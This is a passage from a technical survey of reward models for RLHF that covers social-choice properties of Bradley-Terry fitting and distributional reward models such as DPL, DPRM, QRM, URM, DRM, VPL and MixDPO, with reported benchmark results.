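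There is still a case for b, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with deep but narrower support. They add the classic objection that this can reward blandness. We can't tell from the rankings alone whether a or b is better for people overall. If a's supporters valued it at 3.5 instead of 10, their rankings would be the same, but a's average utility would be 2.1, below b's 2.8.

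### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if its reward models fail these majority conditions. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, and they assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

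Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted reward gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others, and that if all the labels agree with some ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. This holds because each p(a, b) in the data is now 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many opponents it beats. Unanimity can still fail. If the only labels are a over b, b over c and c over a, all three scores are equal, although every recorded comparison of a with b favours a.

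The majorities in this theorem are majorities of the collected labels, and each consists of one person, so following them is much weaker than following the majority of the population. Suppose a different random member of the 60/30/10 population judges each of the three pairs. Then a beats both of the others 36% of the time, and so does b. c wins both its comparisons 4% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24% of cases. The reward therefore follows labels that favour b as often as a. If a single contractor ranks the whole list, as for InstructGPT, the theorem guarantees only that the reward can reproduce that contractor's ranking.

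A neural reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats similar prompts alike, their single labels should average out to roughly the population's percentages, and the reward would again rank options by Borda count. The theorem therefore explains how a reward fits one prompt's labels better than it explains why RLHF succeeds.

For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair and then fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the results. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority. In the example, a has two such wins, b one and c none. When everyone has ranked all the options, this method satisfies unanimity and always puts a Condorcet winner first. But it discards the size of each majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%.

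It still violates Arrow's IIA. Suppose 20 of the 60 people who rank a, b, c switch to c, a, b. Then c beats a by 60 to 40, and each option has one win. This turns a's lead over b into a tie, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

### Scores that share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes all its scores from shared parameters. This can violate even unanimity, with the model scoring a response higher than one that every annotator prefers to it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a network.

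The construction starts with three responses with two features each: d = (2, 1), e = (1, 1) and f = (0, 0). A majority of people want the sum of the features to be high and rank the responses d, e, f. The rest want the first feature to be low and rank them f, e, d. The same majority prefers d to e and e to f, so the best fit makes those two gaps in score equal. The first gap is the weight on the first feature, and the second gap is the sum of both weights, so the second feature gets a weight of zero.

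If a slightly different version of f with features (−0.01, 0.02) is added, both groups prefer it to f, because the sum of its features is higher and its first feature is lower. But the fitted reward gives the second feature no weight and scores the new version below f. Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three responses so that the additions barely change the fit. The two versions of f are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, while the disputed comparisons determine the weights.

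The result holds for a wide class of convex losses, and the same rewards can also fail to match a consistent majority ranking. Ge and colleagues design a different rule that satisfies both conditions, provided each person's ranking fits some weighted sum of the features.

A more flexible reward can still violate unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The counterexample for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, so it grows as the reward becomes more flexible. The paper also finds that better data can help when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Under suitable assumptions, unanimity then holds if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every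 direction. Even with such data, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

Real comparisons are not spread so evenly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes the data as given and allows a separate correction to each response's score. Its method looks for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences, dropping some majority preferences where these form a cycle. The corrections can't be used for new responses, so a second version of the method also penalises mistakes made by the weighted sum alone. On a dataset called Machine Deliberation, the resulting rewards violated the conditions 16% less often than a Bradley-Terry fit with the same features, a modest gain. These counterexamples show that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, but they don't show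 how often full-size models do.

### What no single score can fit

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures how much a reward model loses by giving each response one score, compared with a predictor that knows the true percentage for every pair. This additional loss splits exactly into two parts. The first arises when the network's internal representation treats different responses as identical. The second, called the agreement cost, arises when no set of scores fits the percentages that remain.

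Three responses can form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. A representation that distinguishes all three loses nothing through missing detail, but the best available scores are equal, which gives a loss of 0.057 per comparison. A coarser representation that cannot distinguish the first response from the third loses the same 0.057 through missing detail. Its scores add no further loss, because the remaining percentages are all 50%. The total loss is therefore the same for both representations.

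In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the first part fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a finer representation contains everything in a coarser one, the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot rise, because a reward model can ignore the additional detail. Any increase in the total must then come from how the scores were restricted or fitted.

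Bradley-Terry scores can reduce agreement with the comparisons even when there is no majority cycle. In the population of 60, 30 and 10, the best scores for a, b and c give an average loss of 0.605 per comparison, while predicting with the three true pairwise percentages would give 0.557. A larger network or more comparisons would not close this gap, because the model would still assign only one number to each response.

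## 2023 to 2026: reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) in the paper that introduced hidden context. DPL trains a reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of one number. The distribution should reflect how the response's utility varies with the hidden context. Most later reward models that output distributions learn from other kinds of data, so a wide distribution does not always mean that people disagree.

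### Two versions of DPL

The mean-and-variance version outputs two numbers for each response a, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and treats the utility of a as normally distributed. When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

−ln Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ).

This is Thurstone's 1927 law with zero correlation between every pair of responses, a restriction that matters for IIA. The new element is a neural network that computes the means and standard deviations from the text.

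The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1 and outputs a probability for each. Its loss is

−ln( sum over i and j of p_i(a) × p_j(b) × w_ij ),

where p_i(a) is the probability that a has the i-th utility, and w_ij is 1 if the i-th utility is higher than the j-th, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Suppose a is worth 1 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, while b is worth 4/9 to everyone. The sum is then 0.6, the probability that a wins, and the loss is 0.51 if the annotator prefers a. Unlike a normal distribution, this output can have a separate peak for each camp.

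Comparing a single pair of responses reveals little about the widths of their distributions. In the mean-and-variance version, an even split requires the two means to be equal but is compatible with any standard deviations. The model has to learn the widths from comparisons with responses of different quality. For example, a bland response and a divisive one might both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Against a weak response with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the bland one wins 92% of the time and the divisive one 74%. Against a strong response with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation of 1, they win 8% and 26%. A wide distribution therefore fits a response that loses to poor responses and beats good ones relatively often.

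Preference datasets rarely contain so many comparisons of one response. HH-RLHF, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used, has one pair of responses and one label for each conversation. A model trained on it can learn the width of a response's reward distribution only by treating similar responses alike.

### Disagreement and lack of data

The width of a DPL distribution represents disagreement, not lack of data. If a million people judge a response and half love it while half hate it, its distribution should still be wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the distribution need not shrink to a point even with unlimited data.

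*RewardUQ* (2026) deals with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the judgements themselves. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so each response has one true reward, and it studies reward models that add upper and lower confidence bounds around their estimates. The bounds allow for limited training data, so they should close in on the true reward as the data grow. A response in a rarely used language should have wide bounds but a narrow DPL distribution if everyone would agree on its quality.

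A DPL standard deviation also has no natural unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and they use extra labels for individual responses to fix the scale. Without such labels, a useful measure of hidden context has to be relative. Siththaranjan and colleagues use

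r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² of 1 would mean that the text alone determines utility, and 1 − r² is the share of the variance in utility due to hidden context. Rescaling the utilities multiplies both parts of the variance by the same factor, so r² stays the same.

In the simulation described earlier, hidden context affected only options above 0.8. The options' means have a variance of 0.083, and hidden context adds 0.163 on average, so the true r² is 0.34, even though only a fifth of the options are affected. DPL models trained on these comparisons correctly gave the affected options much wider distributions than the rest.

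### Helpfulness against harmlessness

HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which makes it a natural test for DPL. But most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion better, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators when the dataset was first made.

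The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023, to serve as the reward model. Mixing the two criteria lowered r² in both versions of DPL:

| Labels used for training | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

DPL thus detected the mixture without information about which criterion applied to which pair. The absolute r² values are harder to interpret because they differ substantially between the two versions on the same data. One possible reason is that the researchers stabilised the categorical version by adding a small bonus for spreading probability over more categories, which widens its distributions and tends to lower r².

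They also tested whether the distributions could help prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. They took 187 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection of answers by ChatGPT and Claude. For each prompt, one chatbot had answered safely and the other had not. They counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer. They scored the DPL models' distributions in two ways, by the mean and by the 1% quantile, which is the value that utility falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution the 1% quantile is μ − 2.33s, so it penalises disagreement heavily.

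| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

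The categorical model did best when scored by its low quantile. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on the same labels, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The improvement depended on using the low quantile, since both DPL models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean than a refusal, but also a higher variance, so the refusal had the higher 1% quantile.

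With only 187 pairs, some of these differences may be due to chance. If we treat the models' results as independent, the improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% is about three standard errors, but the one from 25.1% to 20.3% is only about one. The increases for models scored by their means are also within two standard errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not use the reward models to tune a chatbot, so these figures are not jailbreak rates for any chatbot.

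Scoring by a low quantile also penalises responses that people disagree about, even when no one is at risk of harm. In the three-option example from the previous section, the 1% quantiles of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 2, the lowest utility that anyone assigns to each. A model that had learned the three distributions perfectly would therefore rank c first, although 90% of people prefer b to c and c has the lowest average utility. A low quantile makes sense for requests that may be dangerous, but is a poor general rule for choosing responses.

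### Shares of a simulated crowd

If several people rate the same response, a reward model can learn the distribution of their ratings directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, take this approach with a model called DPRM. It predicts what share of people would put a response in each of six categories, each with a fixed reward:

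| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

Its loss is the optimal transport cost, which measures how much probability must move between categories for the prediction to match the actual shares. Each move is weighted by the difference in reward between the two categories, and the loss is the smallest possible total. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. A prediction that puts the 10% under "not helpful, harmless" has a loss of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, while one that puts them under "not helpful, harmful" has a loss of 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, penalizes both mistakes equally.

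The transport loss is only as good as the table of rewards. The table gives the same reward to a harmless but unhelpful response as to a helpful but harmful one, so the loss does not penalize confusing the two.

Li and colleagues used a commercial language model instead of a crowd of human annotators. They prompted it to estimate the six shares for 24,000 responses from HH-RLHF, then to judge the responses as various characters, such as a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an aggressive politician, and averaged these votes into the shares. DPRM's distributions therefore represent differences between people as simulated by a language model.

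They used DPRM to tune Llama-2-7B and compared the result with the untuned model and with one tuned on a Bradley-Terry reward. Human judges saw answers to prompts from a different dataset and picked the best of five:

| Version of the language model | Share of wins, human judges |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 13.6% |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 17.0% |
| DPRM with cross-entropy loss | 17.8% |
| DPRM with Wasserstein loss | 21.9% |
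| DPRM with optimal transport loss | 29.7% |

DPRM with optimal transport clearly did best. The cross-entropy version barely beat the Bradley-Terry reward, so predicting a distribution was not enough by itself. When the language model judged under seven different descriptions, the cross-entropy version lost to the Bradley-Terry reward under six of them. The Wasserstein distance is a power of the same transport cost, so the gap between the last two rows suggests that details of training mattered too. Three of the five options were versions of DPRM, and similar answers may have split the votes between them, as duplicates do.

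Tuning used only the average reward, which discards the disagreement DPRM learned. If half the people find a response helpful and harmless and half find it unhelpful and harmful, its average reward is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. A response that everyone finds harmless but unhelpful has the same average reward.

### Ratings of separate qualities

Many datasets rate responses separately for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Two reward models from 2024 output a distribution of ratings for each attribute and then combine them.

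*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes a quantile reward model (QRM), which estimates a series of evenly spaced quantiles for each attribute. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, training penalizes each point of overestimation nine times as much as a point of underestimation, so the best prediction is the rating that 10% of ratings fall below. If half of the ratings are 1 and half are 9, a model that predicts the average outputs 5, while a quantile model outputs 1 for every quantile below the median and 9 for every quantile above it, which preserves the split.

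A second network then reads the prompt and decides how much weight g_m each attribute m should have. Each quantile Q of the final distribution is the weighted average

Q(τ) = sum over m of g_m × Q_m(τ),

where τ is the level of the quantile, such as 0.1. Dorka calls the result a mixture, but averaging quantiles is different from pooling ratings. Suppose everyone rates a response 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weights. Pooling would put half of the distribution at 10 and half at 0, whereas QRM puts all of it at 5. A conflict between attributes therefore disappears in the final distribution, although it was exactly such a conflict that DPL detected in HH-RLHF.

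On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs for testing reward models, QRM scored 91.2, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Most of that gain came from using attribute ratings. ArmoRM, which also predicts attributes but outputs a single value for each, scored 90.8. If all pairs counted equally, QRM's lead over ArmoRM would be only about 12 pairs. ArmoRM scored slightly higher on safety.

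Dorka also used the distributions to tune a language model cautiously, replacing each reward R with the average of −e^(−λR) over its distribution. With λ = 1, a response that always earns 1 gets a value of −0.37, while one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability gets −0.57. The model tuned this way produced fewer extremely bad responses than one tuned on the usual point estimate.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, use a normal distribution for each attribute instead. Their model, URM, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and they compared two ways of training it. Maximum likelihood chooses the distribution under which the recorded ratings are most probable. The alternative draws a random value from the distribution and penalises its squared distance from the recorded rating R. On average, that penalty is

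(μ − R)² + s²,

so the standard deviation only adds to the loss, and training pushes it towards zero whether or not people disagree. Lou and colleagues found that it did become very small.

This second method nevertheless produced the better scores on RewardBench:

| Output for each attribute | Built on Skywork-RM | Built on FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, no attributes | 92.5 | 84.4 |
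| Single value | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Distribution, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Distribution, squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The version that can represent disagreement scored slightly below a model that outputs a single value in both cases, and the version that beat it had almost no spread left. Lou and colleagues suggest that random draws during training make the model more robust. The squared-error version also averaged the weights of two separately trained models, which may explain some of its advantage over the maximum likelihood version. Lou and colleagues expect maximum likelihood to do better on data that varies more in quality than their carefully prepared set.

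### When the model itself is unsure

Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble of three URMs, called URME, and used the largest gap between their rewards to measure uncertainty caused by gaps in what the models had learned. They tested this measure on multiplication problems such as 233 × 6124, assuming the models had not learned to evaluate such answers. The rewards differed more on these problems than on familiar text.

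But the distributions of a single URM were also wider for multiplication, even though people who check the product have no reason to disagree about it. The width of a URM distribution therefore reflects the model's own uncertainty as well as disagreement in the ratings, although it was meant to capture the disagreement. A wide distribution is a useful warning that a reward may be unreliable, but a poor measure of how divided people are.

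URM's uncertainty estimates worked well as a warning of unreliable scores. In one experiment, a language model generated responses over several rounds, and URM ranked them to produce training pairs for DPO. The language model performed poorly when trained on all the pairs. When trained on only the half with the lowest uncertainty, it did better than with a reward model trained specifically for that language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, penalising responses with high uncertainty also raised the win rate above the 60.2% achieved without a penalty.

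These models differ in which situations should widen their distributions:

| Model | Everyone finds the response helpful but harmful | People disagree about whether it is harmful | The model has seen little similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL, trained on both criteria | yes | yes | no |
| DPRM | no | yes | no |
| QRM and URM | no | yes | no |
| URME, gap between models | no | no | yes |
| *RewardUQ* | no | no | yes |

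A "yes" in the middle column also depends on the training data. If each response has only one rating per attribute, QRM and URM can learn about disagreement only from different ratings of similar responses, and they cannot separate differences between raters from differences between responses.

### Diffusion reward models

Normal distributions have one peak, while categories and quantiles only approximate a distribution's shape. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid choosing a shape in advance by using diffusion, a method best known for generating images. Their model, DRM, takes a known set of ratings r and mixes it with random noise ε:

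noisy ratings = √α × r + √(1 − α) × ε,

where α is between 0 and 1 and varies from example to example. A small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy ratings and a summary of the text by a fixed language model. To judge a new response, DRM starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which leaves one plausible set of ratings for 19 attributes. It does this 32 times, and the 32 results form the distribution.

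A second version of DRM learns from preference pairs. Since pairs contain no ratings, Wang and colleagues assign the preferred response a target of 1/2 and the rejected one a target of −1/2, and add a Bradley-Terry loss. Without that loss, a response's average reward would be its win rate minus 1/2. If its opponents are a random sample of the pool, this is its Borda count shifted by a constant.

Wang and colleagues compared DRM's distributions with repeated human ratings, the most direct test so far of whether such a model captures disagreement. In their dataset, several people had rated each response from 0 to 4, and for 43% of responses the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points. As a baseline, the researchers used the overall distribution of ratings for every response. They measured how far probability would have to move along the rating scale, on average, to turn each predicted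 distribution into the human one. For helpfulness, this distance was 0.80 points for DRM and 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, DRM was again better than the baseline by this measure but slightly worse by two others. The test did not include URM or QRM.

DRM's distributions also had multiple peaks more often when people disagreed. They had multiple peaks for 63% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 56% of responses whose ratings differed by at least two points. But the same was true for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so multiple peaks are only weak evidence that people disagree.

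Because of the settings that make DRM accurate, the share of its samples near a given rating is not a direct estimate of the share of people who would give that rating. At each step, DRM predicts the noise with and without the text and multiplies the difference by 7, which exaggerates the influence of the text. With a factor of 1, which corresponds to the distribution DRM has learned, its score on the benchmark RewardBench v2 falls from 65.6 to 57.6. Using 100 steps instead of 10 lowers the score to 49.4.

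DRM's distributions were more useful for skipping uncertain cases than for adjusting scores to account for uncertainty. When DRM skipped the 30% of cases it was least certain about, its accuracy on the RMB benchmark rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Any scalar reward model could also skip pairs with similar scores, but Wang and colleagues do not compare the two approaches. When DRM judged every case, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved its results by less than 0.4 points.

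### Accuracy compared with a single score

Wang and colleagues also compared several types of reward model on five benchmarks, one of which has two parts. The models below all have roughly eight billion parameters:

| Reward model | Output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | single score | 76.9 |
| DRM, trained on ratings | distribution | 66.2 |
| URM | distribution | 66.1 |
| FsfairX | single score | 64.3 |
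| QRM | distribution | 64.1 |
| ArmoRM | single value per attribute | 62.3 |

The fairest comparison is between DRM and ArmoRM, because they use the same ratings and the same underlying language model. DRM leads by 3.9 points, but more than half of this lead comes from RMB, and ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench v2. The models also differ in that ArmoRM sets the attribute weights for each prompt, while DRM takes a simple average. DRM beats FsfairX, whose language model it uses to read the text, by 1.9 points on average but scores lower on two of the six scores.

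Skywork-Reward-V2 outputs a single score and scores far higher than all the others. An earlier Skywork model of the same size, which also outputs a single score, averaged 64.8. The two Skywork models differ in their training data and underlying language model, and the 12-point gap between them is larger than any gain from a distributional output in this comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained DRM on much less data than the strongest reward models use. Fang and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Frick also found that normal-distribution reward models perform about as well as Bradley-Terry ones.

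These benchmarks only test which response scores higher. Tuning experiments can show whether a distribution helps in practice, but they often reduce it to a single number too. When Wang and colleagues used DRM to tune an eight-billion-parameter language model, they averaged the 32 samples and then the 19 attributes into one reward. The tuned model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 after tuning with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM. Because the tuning used only the average, this modest gain cannot come from avoiding divisive responses.

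## Whether distributional models inherit the failure

A distribution for each response can show that people disagree about it. To predict how a near-copy affects the other options, a model must also represent that people who like "cat" tend to like "feline" too. The three pet messages of Xu and colleagues test this, since "dog" should get half of the choices with or without "feline". Predicted shares given without a source are calculated from the formula for each type of reward model.

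Models that give each person their own scores come close to the right answer if people answer consistently. Models that vary only the strength of preference, or that treat the utilities of different responses as independent, violate Luce's IIA but still do not solve the duplicate problem. Arrow's IIA is harder to avoid because tuning a language model eventually requires one number for each response.

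### Bradley-Terry within each person

Many reward models for diverse users keep the Bradley-Terry formula but let the scores vary from person to person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) both take this approach. *MiCRo* (2025) models the population as a fixed number of types whose shares depend on the prompt. All three are versions of mixed logit.

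Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) uses two networks. An encoder takes a few comparisons by one user and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z, which summarises that user's tastes. A reward network then scores responses using their text and a value of z drawn from this distribution. Training raises the probability of the user's recorded choices, with a penalty when the distribution of z moves away from a fixed prior. Unlike the standard method, VPL requires data that show which comparisons came from the same person.

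As in any mixed logit, Luce's IIA holds for each person but generally fails for the population, because an average of different Bradley-Terry models is not a Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this. The failure of IIA lets "feline" take most of its share from "cat".

Some of the duplicate problem remains, and its size depends on how consistently people answer. Suppose the two camps have equally strong and opposite preferences, and let d be the probability that someone who chooses between "dog" and "cat" twice gives two different answers. Then

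P(dog | dog, cat, feline) = (2 − d) / (4 + d).

To see why, let p be the probability that a dog lover picks "dog" from the pair, so that d = 2p(1 − p). Luce's rule applies within each camp, so a dog lover picks "dog" from the three messages with probability p / (2 − p), and a cat lover does so with probability (1 − p) / (1 + p). The average of the two is the formula above.

If nobody ever changes their answer, "dog" gets exactly half. If 10% do, it gets 46%, and if everyone answers at random, it gets a third, as in plain logit. If some people are more consistent than others but the two camps still mirror each other, the share for "dog" lies between the formula's value and 1/2 − d/3, where d is the fraction who change their answer. For d = 10%, these bounds are 46.3% and 46.7%, so the mix of more and less consistent people hardly matters.

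More duplicates make the remaining error larger. With a score gap of 3 between liked and disliked messages, d is about 9%, and adding one synonym lowers the share of "dog" only to 47%. With nine words for cats, the share falls to 35%. Plain logit would give 10%, so separate scores still help a lot. However, a language model can produce far more than nine versions of the same answer.

Ordinary preference data do not reveal d. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall percentage for each pair. An even split could come from two settled camps, from people who all answer at random, or from people who have no preference but have to pick something. Choosing among the three messages, the first population would pick "dog" half the time, and the second would pick it a third of the time. They also show how to distinguish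 lasting disagreement from momentary noise. If two people disagree with each other more often than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, the difference is due to lasting disagreement.

Uncertainty about one user's preferences has the same effect as disagreement among many users. If a user has given too few answers to show whether they love dogs or cats, VPL's prediction averages over both types and breaks Luce's IIA. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) models this uncertainty as a normal distribution over the difference between two rewards, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over it. If the mean difference is 3, a standard deviation of 2 lowers the predicted preference from 95% to about 87%. When some differences are more uncertain than others, odds need not multiply even for a single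 user.

In the in-context method, a small transformer uses a person's earlier comparisons to predict the next one without retraining. It takes the feature difference for each compared pair, gives it a plus or minus sign according to the person's answer, and averages the results. A fixed linear map then turns this average into scores, so the predictions for each person also obey Luce's IIA. But the paper proves that these predictions can stay wrong for some people however many comparisons the model is given, because the average is not a linear function of the person's true scores.

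This bias can make the duplicate problem worse. Suppose everyone in the training data had a gap of 1 between "dog" and "cat", in one direction or the other, and the model is then applied to two camps with a gap of 3. The average answer rises from 0.46 to 0.91, about double instead of triple, so the model infers a gap of about 2. It would then predict that "dog" falls to 42% when "feline" appears, but the true figure for these people is 47%. The paper's remedy is to record how long people take to answer, which gives some indication of how strong their preferences are.

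In experiments with language models, Poddar and colleagues showed how useful it is to know who is answering. They simulated two users, one who chose the more helpful response and one who chose the more honest one, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model was 49.8% accurate, DPL 49.6% and VPL 74.8%. With four simulated users, VPL was 61.5% accurate and the other two about 53%.

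These figures don't show that VPL describes the population better than DPL does. Only VPL had information about the user, and without it no model can predict which of two opposed users is answering. The comparison also used only pairs, so it did not test how the models respond to duplicates.

### One shared score with varying strength

MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues, gives each response one score that everybody shares, and lets only the strength of preference vary. It is a version of DPO, in which a response's score is the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. Let Δ be the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. MixDPO minimises the average of

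−ln( average of σ(β × Δ) over the distribution of β ),

where β is the strength of preference. DPO uses a single fixed β, while MixDPO learns a distribution of positive values along with the language model. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, for which they approximated the inner average with 16 random draws, and a gamma distribution, for which they derived an exact formula.

Odds no longer multiply when the strength β varies. Suppose β is 0.5 in half of the judgements and 2 in the other half, and a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0. Then a beats b, and b beats c, 75% of the time each. A Bradley-Terry model with those percentages would predict that a beats c 90% of the time, while the mixture predicts 86%.

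MixDPO still makes exactly the same error as plain logit in the pet example. A positive β never changes which option has the higher score, so an even split on every pair requires equal scores. Equal scores give each of the three messages a third of the choices.

When one option is more popular, letting β vary between judgements helps somewhat. Suppose β is zero in half of the judgements, so that people choose at random, and infinite in the other half, so that they always choose the higher-scoring option. The favourite then wins 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 of its comparisons with one rival. If an exact duplicate of the rival is added, the favourite's share falls to 1/6 + 1/2, or about 0.67. The correct share is still 0.75, and Luce's rule would give 0.60, so the mixture removes a little under half of the error in Luce's rule.

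Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, and not disagreement about what quality is. They nevertheless found improvements on datasets with diverse annotators. They tuned two small language models with DPO and MixDPO, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers with those of the same models before this stage. These are the win rates:

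| Dataset and language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

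PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes prompts about values and controversies. Community Alignment was designed to cover different cultures. Each win rate comes from 425 test prompts, and only five of the twelve differences from DPO were statistically significant. Three of those were gains, all with Pythia, and two were losses for the gamma version on HH-RLHF. On PRISM, MixDPO also fitted the recorded preferences of demographic groups better than DPO.

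Since MixDPO can't represent opposite tastes, these gains must have another source. MixDPO may be less sensitive to labels that contradict its scores. If β is always 1 and the rejected response leads by ten points, the loss is about 10. If β is instead zero for half of the judgements, the loss for any such label is at most −ln(1/4), or 1.39. The average β may also matter, because it was fixed at 0.1 in DPO but could change in MixDPO.

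Imai and colleagues also propose using the learned variance of β to measure how diverse a dataset's preferences are. This variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF and stayed higher on the other two datasets. But anonymous labels can look the same whether annotators disagree about which response is better or have only weak preferences, so the variance of β cannot distinguish the two.

### Independent distributions for each response

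DPL can represent a response that some people love and others hate, but its loss treats the utilities of any two responses as independent draws. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' definition of hidden context, a single z determines a person's utility for every response. DPL models the distribution of each response's utility without the z that connects them, so it cannot represent that the people who like "cat" are the same people who like "feline".

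Take the mean-and-variance version. Give all three messages the same mean, "cat" and "feline" a standard deviation of 1, and "dog" a standard deviation of s. Every pair then splits evenly, whatever s is. "Dog" wins the choice among three if it beats both words for a cat. The two differences in utility share the draw for "dog", so their correlation is s² / (s² + 1), and

P(dog | dog, cat, feline) = 1/4 + arcsin( s² / (s² + 1) ) / (2π).

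This is 27% at s = 1/3, 33% at s = 1 and 43% at s = 3. It approaches 25% when "dog" has a very narrow distribution and 50% when it has a very wide one. These models all fit every pair perfectly but give widely different probabilities for the set of three. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) defines the target of preference learning as the probability of each preference within a pair, and by that standard all of them are equally good.

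A very wide distribution for "dog" fails when "dog" is the message with a synonym, as in the earlier example with independent noise. If "dog" and "hound" both have s = 3, "cat" gets 27% of the choices instead of 50%. The share of "dog" against two cat words and the share of "cat" against two dog words should add up to 100%, but with independent normal distributions they add up to between 67% and 75%.

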